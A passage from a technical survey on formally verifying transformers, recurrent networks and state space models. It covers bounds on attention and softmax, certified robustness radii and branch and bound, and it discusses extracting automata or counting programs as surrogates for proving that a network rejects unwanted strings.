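
Attention scores contain products of two varying numbers, which also need bounds. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 2. Then x, y, 2 − x and 2 − y are never negative, and neither are their products. From xy ≥ 0 and (2 − x)(2 − y) ≥ 0 we get two planes below the product, 0 and 2x + 2y − 4. From x(2 − y) ≥ 0 and (2 − x)y ≥ 0 we get two planes above it, 2x and 2y. For general ranges, the lower planes are

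$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$

where l and u are the lower and upper ends of each range. In the example, these planes and their average have the following values:

| x, y | xy | First plane: 0 | Second plane: 2x + 2y − 4 | Average: x + y − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

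Shi and colleagues always used the first plane, because no other plane below the product has a smaller average gap over the box. In this example the average gap is 1. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that the second plane has the same average gap, and so does every mixture of the two. But a proof depends on the gap at the input where the network comes closest to violating the claim. If that input gives x = y = 2, the second plane is exact and the first is 4 too low. Huang and colleagues therefore adjust the mixture for each claim by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks.

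Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derive the same mixtures in a different way. The larger of two planes A and B is A + relu(B − A). Replacing this ReLU with its lower line α(B − A) gives (1 − α)A + αB. Methods for choosing α in ordinary ReLU networks then also work for attention.

Huang and colleagues also tried a curved lower bound. In the example, it is (x + y)(x + y − 2)/2, which touches xy at all four corners of the box and has an average gap of only ⅔. It bends upward, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound. But in their robustness tests, the mixtures gave better average results than the tangent planes in every setting.

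Zonotopes are multiplied term by term. If x = 1 + ε₁ and y = 1 + ε₂, with each error term between −1 and 1, their product is 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₁ε₂. An ordinary zonotope can't contain ε₁ε₂, so a new error term ε₃, also between −1 and 1, replaces it. This gives a range of −2 to 4, although the true range is 0 to 4. Polynomial zonotopes can keep products of error terms. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to represent the products of queries and keys exactly, although softmax and layer normalisation still add new error terms.

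### A softmax over two positions

Suppose attention covers two positions, the first with a score between 1 and 2 and the second with a score between 0 and 1. The first position's weight is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

Interval arithmetic puts the numerator between 2.72 and 7.39 and the denominator between 3.72 and 10.11. Dividing these ranges bounds the weight between 0.27 and 1.99, even though no weight can exceed 1. The bound is loose because the calculation allows $e^{s_1}$ to take different values in the numerator and the denominator.

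If we write the weight as $1/(1 + e^{s_2 - s_1})$, each score occurs only once. The difference $s_2 - s_1$ lies between −2 and 0, so the exact range of the weight is 0.50 to 0.88. The second position's weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.50.

The same problem occurs when the weights multiply the values. Suppose the values are 4 and 5. If the two weights vary independently, the output 4α₁ + 5α₂ ranges from 2.60 to 6.02. But the weights always add up to 1, so the output is 5 − α₁ and ranges only from 4.12 to 4.50. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves this dependence by building all the weights from the same error terms.

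As described earlier, checking every corner gives exact bounds when the values are fixed and each score varies independently within an interval. A row of K positions has $2^K$ corners, but *Vertex-Softmax* shows that checking K + 1 of them is enough. To find the minimum, we sort the positions by value, give the m positions with the lowest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest scores, and try every m from 0 to K. For 49 positions, this takes 50 calculations instead of about 563 trillion.

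No method that uses only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound. Tightening it further requires information about how the scores relate to each other or to the values.

Zonotopes have an extra difficulty with the exponential. For a score between −2 and 2, the narrowest band of parallel lines around $e^s$ goes down to −2.9, although $e^s$ is always positive. The sum of exponentials could then appear to be zero or negative, which makes the division meaningless. Winninger and colleagues give a rule for choosing a flatter band that never goes below 0 but is wider, so the bounds on the exponential are looser.

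### How the bounds loosen with depth and length

Researchers usually measure a method by its certified radius, the largest distance ε for which the method can prove that the model's answer stays the same. The verifier finds this radius by binary search, which took Huang and colleagues about 15 queries for each word they tested.

Shi and colleagues trained transformers to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They let the vector of one word move by up to ε in ℓ2 distance and averaged the results over ten test sentences. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changed the model's answer. The distance to this word is an upper bound on the true radius, the largest distance the vector can move in any direction without changing the answer.

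| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the interval radius by a factor of several hundred or more. Linear bounds do far better, but their radius still falls from 48 to 7 per cent of the distance in the last column. That distance hardly changes with depth, so most of the decline probably comes from the bounds. On SST, a collection of short film reviews, the share falls more slowly, from 69 to 29 per cent.

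Errors compound from layer to layer because the average gap between a product and the plane that best bounds it equals the product of the half-widths of the two factors' ranges. Doubling both ranges quadruples the gap, and the next layer then starts from wider ranges. Huang and colleagues note that changing one word also changes the vectors at every position from the second attention layer on.

Longer inputs add more uncertain terms to every weighted sum. *Vertex-Softmax* tested this on artificial attention problems, with 600 trials at each length. Even with an exact softmax step, the share of trials certified fell from 18 per cent at 4 positions to 5.3 per cent at 8, 0.7 per cent at 16, and zero at 32 and above.

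Loose bounds explain only part of this decline. A model's margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any other answer. Between 4 and 128 positions, the smallest margin an attack could find fell from 0.25 to 0.01 on average, so the claims became harder to prove. The gap between this margin and the proven bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

### Splitting the input region

Smaller input ranges give tighter bounds, so a verifier can split the region and prove the claim for each piece. In the first example, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1½ for x between −1 and 1. If we split the range at 0, the bound is ½ for the left half, but the right half's bound of 1 is still too high. With four equal pieces, the largest bound is ¾, which is below 0.8 and completes the proof.

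Splitting at 0 tightens linear bounds even more, because relu(x) is linear on each side. For the product of x and y, halving both ranges gives four boxes and reduces the average gap in each from 1 to ¼.

Branch and bound applies this idea selectively. It computes bounds for a region, stops if they prove the claim, and otherwise splits the region and repeats. With enough splitting, the bounds come arbitrarily close to the true range, so the method eventually proves any claim that holds with some margin.

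But the number of pieces can become unmanageable. A word vector in TinyBERT, a small language model, has 312 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce about $10^{94}$ pieces. The verifier therefore has to choose its splits carefully.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound from ReLU to other nonlinear functions. The paper's tool, GenBaB, uses the existing linear bounds to estimate which split would help most, and looks up a good splitting point in a precomputed table. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

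Within a time limit, splitting can certify fewer instances than a single-pass method. *Vertex-Softmax* compared its single-pass method with branch and bound on small attention blocks, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. In one setting, branch and bound certified 50 per cent of the instances and the single-pass method 62.5 per cent. Across the selected tests, branch and bound averaged 268 to 395 seconds per instance, while the single-pass method took less than 0.1 seconds.

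### Results for transformers

Shi and colleagues published the first verification method for transformers in 2020. Pure backward substitution is slow for attention because every position depends on every other. They therefore bounded the attention layers with a forward pass that tracks only the words that may change. On small test models, this cut the time from 140–181 seconds to about 25, with almost no loss of precision. Their main models had up to three layers. They did not try BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, because the bounds would have been too loose.

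A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced DeepT in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*. It uses zonotopes in which some error terms share a joint ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, which lets the zonotopes fit ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls more closely. Bonaert and colleagues report average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method's, but Huang and colleagues say DeepT is faster than the backward method of Shi and colleagues and not more precise. The two comparisons may have used different versions of the earlier method.

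Recent work improves individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) replaced the usual linear bounds on softmax with planes that touch tighter curved bounds, which verified more images and film reviews. The improved softmax step in *Vertex-Softmax* was tested on one-layer models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03. The share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent with 16 image patches, and from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent with 49, so adding positions doesn't always reduce the share certified.

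The gains were smaller on harder tasks. For ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent. For pictures of clothing and a complete transformer block, it rose from 5.6 to 14 per cent of all test images. The model classified 70.8 per cent of the unchanged images correctly.

Huang and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiments with their adjustable planes, using 20 sentences from each dataset. For three-layer models, their better method increased the average ℓ2 radius from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. The improvement was small but consistent, with the method giving the largest radius for 58 of the 60 words tested on Yelp and 44 of the 50 on SST. Verifying one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the older method. The older method's radius on Yelp was 0.130 in this paper and 0.072 in the 2020 paper, but the two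 papers used separately trained models and different sentences, so their radii are not directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues tested deeper models with ten networks and 1,400 verification tasks. With six layers, their optimised planes gave radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's. With TinyBERT, which has four layers, the factor was up to 2.7. A simpler rule that chooses α = 0 or α = 1 for each product gave smaller gains but was much faster. Average times per task on SST, in seconds, were:

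| Model | Older method | Rule for α | Optimised α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.1 | 1.8 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11 | 13 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

These experiments also use models that are easier to verify. Layer normalisation ordinarily divides each vector by its standard deviation, which is hard to bound. Shi and colleagues left out this division, as did Liu and colleagues in their standard models. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same, but a proof for the modified model does not apply to a model with ordinary normalisation.

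The language models in these experiments are small. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers, and TinyBERT. Huang and colleagues left out larger pre-trained models because current verification techniques and their own hardware were too limited. Models in wide use today are much larger and process much longer texts. Winninger and colleagues, who work on zonotopes for large language models, say their method is not yet usable at that scale.

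### Recurrent networks and state space models

LSTMs and GRUs multiply the output of a sigmoid by that of a hyperbolic tangent, and both vary with the input. *RNN-Guard* (2023) passes zonotopes through these networks and bounds each product between two planes. It also uses these bounds in training, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight.

A recurrent network's state summarises all the words processed so far, which helps a verifier handle edits that change the length of a text. If an attacker may duplicate up to three words in a 50-word sentence, there are 20,876 ways to choose them. A verifier can avoid testing each one by keeping a set of possible states for each combination of the number of words processed and the number of duplications used, which makes 204 sets.

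The request counter from the first section shows how this works. It goes up by 1 on a and down by 1 on b, but never below 0. For the word ab with at most one duplication, the calculation is:

| Symbols of ab read | State with no duplication | States with one duplication |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 |
| ab | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The last entry combines aab, which ends at 1, and abb, which ends at 0.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) lets users define the permitted edits, such as synonym substitution and word duplication, in a small language. It certifies LSTMs against combinations of edits that are too numerous to test one by one. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends this approach to transformers that read from left to right by rewriting their attention layer as a recurrent network.

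For an SSM, the bounds can sometimes hold for inputs of any length. Suppose one coordinate has the update $h_t = g\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with a fixed gate g, and each $x_t$ lies in an interval of width 1. The width of the state's interval then follows the rule

$$\text{width}_t = |g| \cdot \text{width}_{t-1} + 1.$$

With g = ½, the widths are 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on, and never exceed 2. With g = 1, the width grows by 1 at every symbol, so the bound eventually becomes useless.

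Box bounds also become loose when a gate mixes coordinates. If a gate rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After 20 such steps, the box is 1,024 times as wide, although rotation does not enlarge the true set. A diagonal gate avoids this problem because it keeps each coordinate separate.

Work on verifying SSMs with such bounds is scarce. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts: When the Abstract Domain Matches the Recurrence* (2026) addresses interval bounds for recurrent updates over inputs of unlimited length.

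### What the certificates cover in real text

Most of the text experiments above certify a ball around a word's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words, which may limit its practical value for text.

Using a larger ball may not help, because words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. Suppose "good" is at (1, 0), "great" at (1.8, 0.2) and "bad" at (1.1, 0.5). A ball around "good" needs a radius of about 0.82 to include "great", but "bad" is only about 0.51 away. If the model correctly changes its answer when "bad" replaces "good", no sound method can certify a ball large enough to include "great".

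Most experiments also change only one word in a sentence. Huang and colleagues did not test changes to more than three words, because the radii would have been too small to compare usefully.

Allowing only listed synonyms at each position is closer to what people mean by robustness. For each position, the verifier draws a box around the vectors of the permitted words. In the example, the box for "good" and "great" runs from 1 to 1.8 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.2 in the second, so it excludes "bad". One calculation then covers every combination of substitutions, which is about 9.8 million sentences if there are five options at each of ten positions.

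Bonaert and colleagues used DeepT to certify transformers against substitutions from a list of synonyms at every position in long sentences. They report a high success rate and say that testing every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, so it does not apply if an attacker uses a different one or rephrases the whole sentence.

All of these text certificates start from a particular sentence, whereas universal rejection usually concerns every string with the unwanted property, up to some length or without any limit. To cover all strings of ten tokens, the verifier would need a box at each position that contains the vectors of the entire vocabulary. Such a box would be far larger than the balls in these experiments, and after a few layers of attention the bounds would almost certainly allow every output. Splitting the boxes would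 tighten the bounds, but splitting them down to single tokens would amount to testing all $10^{47}$ prompts.

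## Checking a simpler stand-in for the network

Finite automata and short programs are far easier to analyse than neural networks, even when the question covers infinitely many words. A verifier can therefore derive a simpler model, called a surrogate, from the network, answer the question for the surrogate, and then work out what the answer implies for the network.

If the surrogate accepts an unwanted word, running the network on that word shows whether it is a real witness or a spurious one. Suppose the surrogate accepts every unwanted word that the network accepts. Then if the surrogate rejects every unwanted word, the network does too. This guarantee holds even if the two differ on other words, for example because the surrogate accepts words that the network rejects.

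Translating hard-attention transformers into temporal logic, as described earlier, gives an exact stand-in, but the formula can be exponentially large. Most other methods produce smaller stand-ins with a weaker connection to the network.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's algorithm L* (1987) learns a finite automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given word belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if not, the teacher returns a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained recurrent network as the teacher.

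An example is the request counter from the first section, which accepts when no request is open, with the alphabet reduced to a and b. L* first queries the network on the shortest words. The network accepts the empty word, b and ab, and rejects a and aa. Two states are enough to reproduce these answers, so L* constructs a candidate automaton with the states "clear" and "waiting", which accepts a word if every a is later followed by a b.

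This automaton accepts aab, but the network rejects it because one request is still open. The teacher returns aab as a counterexample, and L* now also tests what happens when a b follows each prefix:

| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | reject | reject |
| aaa | reject | reject |
| aab | reject | accept |

The rows for a and aa differ, so the two words must lead to different states. The next proposed automaton has three states, for 0, 1 and "2 or more" open requests. The word aaabb is a counterexample, so L* adds a fourth state. If the counter has unlimited precision, L* never stops, because no finite automaton recognises the language. If the counter has three bits, L* stops after six counterexamples with an eight-state automaton that is equivalent to the network.

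Angluin proved that L* finds the smallest correct automaton for a regular language if the teacher answers correctly. Membership queries are easy to answer, since this only requires running the network on the word. But an equivalence query is a verification question, and it is undecidable for recurrent networks with unlimited precision. Practical methods replace it with an approximate check, so their guarantees depend on that check.

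### Comparing two approximations

Weiss and colleagues divide the network's state vectors into finitely many cells. This gives a second automaton, in which the first vector to reach a cell determines how the whole cell behaves. Their method explores this automaton and L*'s proposed automaton in parallel.

If the network and the proposal classify a visited word differently, that word is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when two words reach the same cell but different states of the proposal. Some suffix is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other, so the method appends it to both words and runs the network on both results. If the network disagrees with the proposal on either extended word, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise, the cell contains vectors that behave differently, and the method splits it.

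Every counterexample found in this way is real, and every state of the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. A large automaton is therefore a sign that the network has learned something complicated. However, Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two approximations can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. They extracted automata from 54 networks trained on small random languages, and 36 of the automata matched the intended language exactly. One extraction stopped too early, with a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

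The method was better at exposing faults. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on balanced brackets mixed with letters until it classified all of its roughly 44,700 training words correctly. As with the request counter, each counterexample increased the nesting depth the proposed automaton could handle by one. After depth 8, the method found an unbalanced word that the network accepts. Random sampling, also limited to 400 seconds, got no further than depth 2.

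Another network classified simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepts "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. However, the method never produced a usable surrogate. The last automaton it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words.

### Checking the property while learning

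A verifier may not need an accurate model of the whole network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the specification as an automaton A that accepts all permitted words, and ask whether the network accepts only words that A accepts. Each time L* proposes an automaton H, their method does the following:

1. It checks whether H accepts any word that A rejects, using a product automaton.
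2. If so, it runs the network on that word. If the network accepts it, the word is a witness and the specification is false. Otherwise the word goes back to L* as a counterexample.
3. If H accepts only permitted words, the method draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Such a word also goes back to L*. If none turns up, the method reports that the network meets the specification.

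Suppose the specification for the request counter is that every a is eventually followed by a b. L*'s first proposal accepts exactly the words that satisfy this, so it passes the first check. It also accepts every word that the network accepts, so it passes the random test too. The method stops with a two-state automaton, even though no finite automaton describes the network's language.

Now suppose the network must reject every word that contains aa. The two-state proposal accepts aab, but the network rejects it, so aab is a spurious counterexample. The three-state proposal accepts aabb, and so does the network, so aabb is a witness that the network violates the requirement.

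The random test draws each symbol uniformly and stops after each one with a fixed probability. Khmelnitsky and colleagues chose the sample size so that, with 99.95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 in 2,000 such words break the specification and are still accepted by the network. The first test needs about 16,600 words, and each later one about 1,400 more. (The paper's formula for plain random testing swaps the error rate and the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, but both were 0.0005 in the experiments.)

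They compared three methods on 138 specifications for 30 LSTMs, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of witness | Average number of words tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extracting an automaton first | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

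The property-directed method was the fastest, and its witnesses were short enough to study. Its automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extraction came first. It could often turn one witness into many by repeating a loop in the automaton. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and repeating the part abce up to 100 times always gave another wrongly accepted word. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such loops for 81 of the 109 errors.

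But in at least 13 cases, random testing found errors that the property-directed method missed. If the average time covers all 138 cases, at most four can have timed out, so the method must have reported that several specifications held when they did not. This does not contradict its guarantee, which allows rare errors.

Finite automata are a poor fit for sequences of numbers, such as prices, because they cannot store a value and compare it with a later one. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn automata with a few registers for storing values, and use LSTMs and transformers only to label examples. They accept a surrogate if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 fresh samples. In a single round of testing, this gives 95 per cent confidence that the two agree on at least 90 per cent of inputs from the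 same source. In one test, a surrogate with four states and one register distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits with 95.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 98.5 per cent for the networks.

Hong and colleagues can check the surrogate's robustness exactly, including against changes that make the sequence longer or shorter. They point out that the result applies only to the surrogate. The network's answer may still change near an input where the surrogate's answer stays the same.

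### Counting programs

Researchers use the counting language C-RASP as a different kind of stand-in for transformers. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each with a value at every position of the word. A counting rule such as #a gives the number of a's so far. A Boolean rule can test the current symbol, compare counts and combine earlier rules. The program accepts if its last rule is true at the last position.

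The following program, adapted from Jiang and colleagues, recognises balanced brackets, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one:

```
A = #a
B = #b
V = A < B
D = (#V = 0) and (A = B)
```

V marks positions where more brackets have closed than opened. D is true if this has never happened and both counts are equal. On abba, the counts are equal at the end, but the third position has already broken the rule:

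| Symbol | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | true | false |
| #V | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | true | false | false |

In Lustre, the language for embedded systems into which Jiang and colleagues translate these programs, each count becomes a running total:

```
A = (0 -> pre(A)) + (if a then 1 else 0)
```

Here pre(A) is the value at the previous position, and the arrow supplies 0 at the first position, where there is no previous value.

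One property to check is that no accepted word ends in a, written `check not (a and D)`. Suppose the current symbol is a and A equals B. One position earlier, A was smaller by 1 and B was the same, so V was true there. #V is therefore at least 1 now, and D is false. At the first position, an a gives A = 1 and B = 0, so D is also false there. This argument uses only two neighbouring positions but covers words of every length. Kind 2, the model checker that Jiang and colleagues use, searches for such arguments with SMT solvers. When a property is false, Kind 2 returns a counterexample, such as bbb for the claim that a word is balanced whenever it contains three b's.

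Yang and colleagues proved that no tool can settle every such question, even for programs with only two levels of nested counting. The bracket program has two levels because it counts the positions where one count is below another.

### Learning programs from examples

Jiang and colleagues also search for programs that fit labelled words. Their search changes one rule at a time and keeps a change if the new program misclassifies fewer words, or if it misclassifies the same number but is simpler. To avoid getting stuck, the search also keeps some changes that make the program worse, often at first and less often as it goes on.

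The test covered 18 languages, with 1,000 labelled words for each. Using only examples, the search found programs with perfect accuracy on the training and test words for 13 of the languages. Its program for balanced brackets was 99.5 per cent accurate on the test words, so it did not capture the language exactly.

Combining the search with Kind 2 removes such errors. The tool can minimise a reference program, as described earlier. In constrained learning, it gets labelled words and a reference program, and must find a program that fits the examples and accepts nothing that the reference rejects. Whenever a check fails, the counterexample joins the training words. With a limit of 300 seconds, minimisation succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages and constrained learning for 11. Some of the times, in seconds, were:

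| Language | Minimisation: search | Minimisation: checks | Constrained learning: search | Constrained learning: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a's | 1.4 | 11.2 | 28.9 | 8.3 |
| Balanced brackets | 27.7 | 41.7 | failed | failed |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 68.5 | 48.2 |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 12 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 88.7 | 42.4 | failed | failed |

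A successful check proves exact equivalence to the reference program, so if that program is wrong, the check proves equivalence to the wrong language. Two of the published reference programs do not match their descriptions. The program for "at least as many a's as b's" accepts words with at least as many b's as a's, and the program for "at least one a" checks for a b.

None of these programs came from a neural network. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers separately on many of the same tasks. One task was to recognise words made up of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's, where any block may be empty. The search found a program with perfect test accuracy on this task, but the trained transformer classified 66 per cent of words correctly at its training lengths and about half of longer words, so proofs about the program do not apply to this transformer.

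Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that C-RASP programs with k levels of counting recognise the same languages as k-layer transformers that round all numbers except those inside attention. A proof about a program translated from such a transformer therefore also holds for the transformer. But real hardware also rounds inside attention, and Jiang and colleagues note that the existing translations work only for idealised transformers.

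Trained models follow the theory to some extent. It predicts that a transformer with k layers can recognise words with k + 2 alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not k + 3. In experiments, two-layer models scored 100 per cent with four blocks and 51 per cent with five, and three-layer models scored 100 per cent with five blocks and 37 per cent with six. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) likewise found that C-RASP predicts which simple languages trained transformers can still handle as inputs get longer. These results make C-RASP a plausible language for surrogates, but they do not identify the program that a given transformer computes.

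The network could label the training words instead. The search would then look for a program that imitates the network, but agreement on examples would not prove the two equivalent. Yang and colleagues show that two different C-RASP programs of modest size can agree on all words up to some length, and that no computable function of their size bounds this length. For a restricted version of C-RASP that matches transformers with rounding everywhere, words of exponential length are enough to tell any two programs apart. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether some natural class between these two has manageable bounds.

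### Attention as a running average

Finite automata and C-RASP programs accept or reject a word, but a language model assigns probabilities. A weighted automaton also outputs a number for each word. It has a number on each transition, multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the word, and adds the products. Agarwal and colleagues propose turning a transformer into a recurrent network and then approximating that network by a weighted automaton.

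The first step updates attention's sums from left to right, as described earlier. For a fixed query, let $s_i$ be the score and $v_i$ the value at position i. The recurrent network keeps the sum of weights $S_i$ and the average so far $f_i$:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + e^{s_i}, \qquad f_i = \frac{S_{i-1}}{S_i}\, f_{i-1} + \frac{e^{s_i}}{S_i}\, v_i$$

Suppose three positions have weights $e^{s_i}$ of 1, 1 and 2 and values 4, 0 and 3:

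| Position | Weight | Value | Sum of weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The last average equals the output of attention, (4 + 0 + 6)/4 = 2.5. The published construction then divides by the sum of weights again, which would give 0.625. Its proof treats f as the total, here 10, but the update rule already computes the average, so leaving out the last division fixes the error.

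A more serious problem is that the recurrence requires knowing the last symbol's query in advance. Without it, the network needs a separate pair of sums for every possible query, as in the memory tables described earlier. A single layer without positional encodings needs one pair for each symbol in the vocabulary, but deeper layers, which Agarwal and colleagues do not cover, can need far more.

### A table of prefixes and suffixes

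The second step records the network's outputs in a table called a Hankel matrix. Each row belongs to a prefix p, each column to a suffix s, and the entry is the network's output on the joined word ps. L* fills in a similar table with "accept" and "reject". By a classical theorem of Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a weighted automaton with d states can compute a function if and only if the function's infinite table has rank at most d. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose linear combinations give every row in the table.

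Even very simple attention has no exact weighted automaton. Suppose a head gives every position equal weight and outputs the share of a's in the word. Part of its table is:

| Prefix | No suffix | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| ab | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| abb | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

These nine entries are the start of the Hilbert matrix, which has infinite rank because no row is a linear combination of the others, however far the table extends. But a table of rank 2 matches all nine to within 0.003, so a small automaton may be a good approximation for short words.

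Agarwal and colleagues build the table from all prefixes and suffixes of up to θ symbols, keep its r most important patterns, and read off an automaton with r states. If the table has rank r, the automaton is exact for all words of up to θ symbols. Otherwise, its error on these words depends on how closely a rank-r table approximates the original.

The table's size grows exponentially with θ. With two symbols and θ = 10, it has about 4 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about $6 \cdot 10^{18}$. Filling it in requires running the network on every word of up to 2θ symbols. The guarantee covers only words of up to θ symbols, so the network's output on each of them is known before the automaton is built. Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the method, and they identify this exponential growth as the main obstacle.

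A method that fills in only part of the table might avoid this problem. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examined similar tables of real language models' scores before softmax and found that they have approximately low rank. Relations between prefixes that held for ordinary continuations also held for nonsense ones. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a model whose rank is exactly low is essentially equivalent to a simple recurrent model in which each symbol selects an affine update of the state. These results make small surrogates for language models more plausible, but a pattern in a sample of prefixes and continuations does not bound a surrogate's error on words outside the sample.

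### Testing whether two models generate the same text

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test for comparing a language model with a known weighted automaton when only the model's outputs are available. The test measures the distance between their distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all words.

The test first chooses a length θ that the automaton's words rarely exceed. It then draws words from the model and rejects if too many are longer than θ. Otherwise it compares the frequencies of the shorter words with the probabilities the automaton gives them.

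According to the theorem, the test will probably accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε. No finite sample can achieve this, because distances just below and just above ε are practically indistinguishable. The method relies on a standard test that needs a gap, for example between ε/3 and ε, where it may give either answer, and the theorem would need such a gap too.

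The number of samples also grows almost in proportion to the number of words with at most θ symbols. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about $10^{45}$ samples.

If the test could run and found a distance of at most ε, the probabilities that the model and the automaton assign to any set of words would differ by at most ε/2. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the automaton never generates unwanted text, the model generates it at most 5 per cent of the time. This bound applies only under the conditions of the test, so a particular prompt might still lead to unwanted text every time.

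### How strong the link to the network is

All these methods can analyse the surrogate exactly. They differ in what they establish about the network when the surrogate produces no unwanted word:

| Surrogate | Evidence linking it to the network | Conclusion about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | proof of equivalence | it accepts no unwanted word |
| C-RASP program learned from labelled words | none | none |
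| Automaton from Weiss and colleagues | agreement with a second approximation | no stated bound on errors |
| Automaton from Khmelnitsky and colleagues | random words | it probably accepts few unwanted words from the same source |
| Weighted automaton that passes the identity test | sampled outputs | it probably generates unwanted text rarely |

Khmelnitsky and colleagues give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. "Probably" refers to the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and "approximately" to the errors that remain even if the sample is representative. Drawing more samples reduces both but cannot eliminate either.

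Such a guarantee can be meaningless if unwanted words are rare. Suppose only one in a million random words has the unwanted property. A network that accepts every unwanted word then has an error rate of one in a million, far below the limit of 1 in 2,000, so it will almost certainly pass. Drawing the test words from the unwanted set solves this problem, because the result then bounds the share of unwanted words that the network accepts.

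Sampling can still miss individual words, such as the single word of length 15 that the three-bit request counter misclassifies. A sample of 16,600 words of that length has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. An attacker can search for such words, so protecting against chosen inputs requires either an exact translation or a proof that the surrogate accepts every unwanted word that the network accepts.

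## Explanations and circuit claims as checkable statements

People who use a spam filter may want to know why it rejected a message, and researchers may want to know which internal parts of a network produced an answer. Many such explanations are too vague to be true or false. But if someone states an explanation as a claim about every input in some set, a verifier can try to prove it or find a counterexample.

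### Features that guarantee a decision

An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of input features that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other features are. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter with a set E of indicators, such as suspicious words. A subset E′ of E explains rejection if the filter accepts (lets through) no message that contains all of E′.

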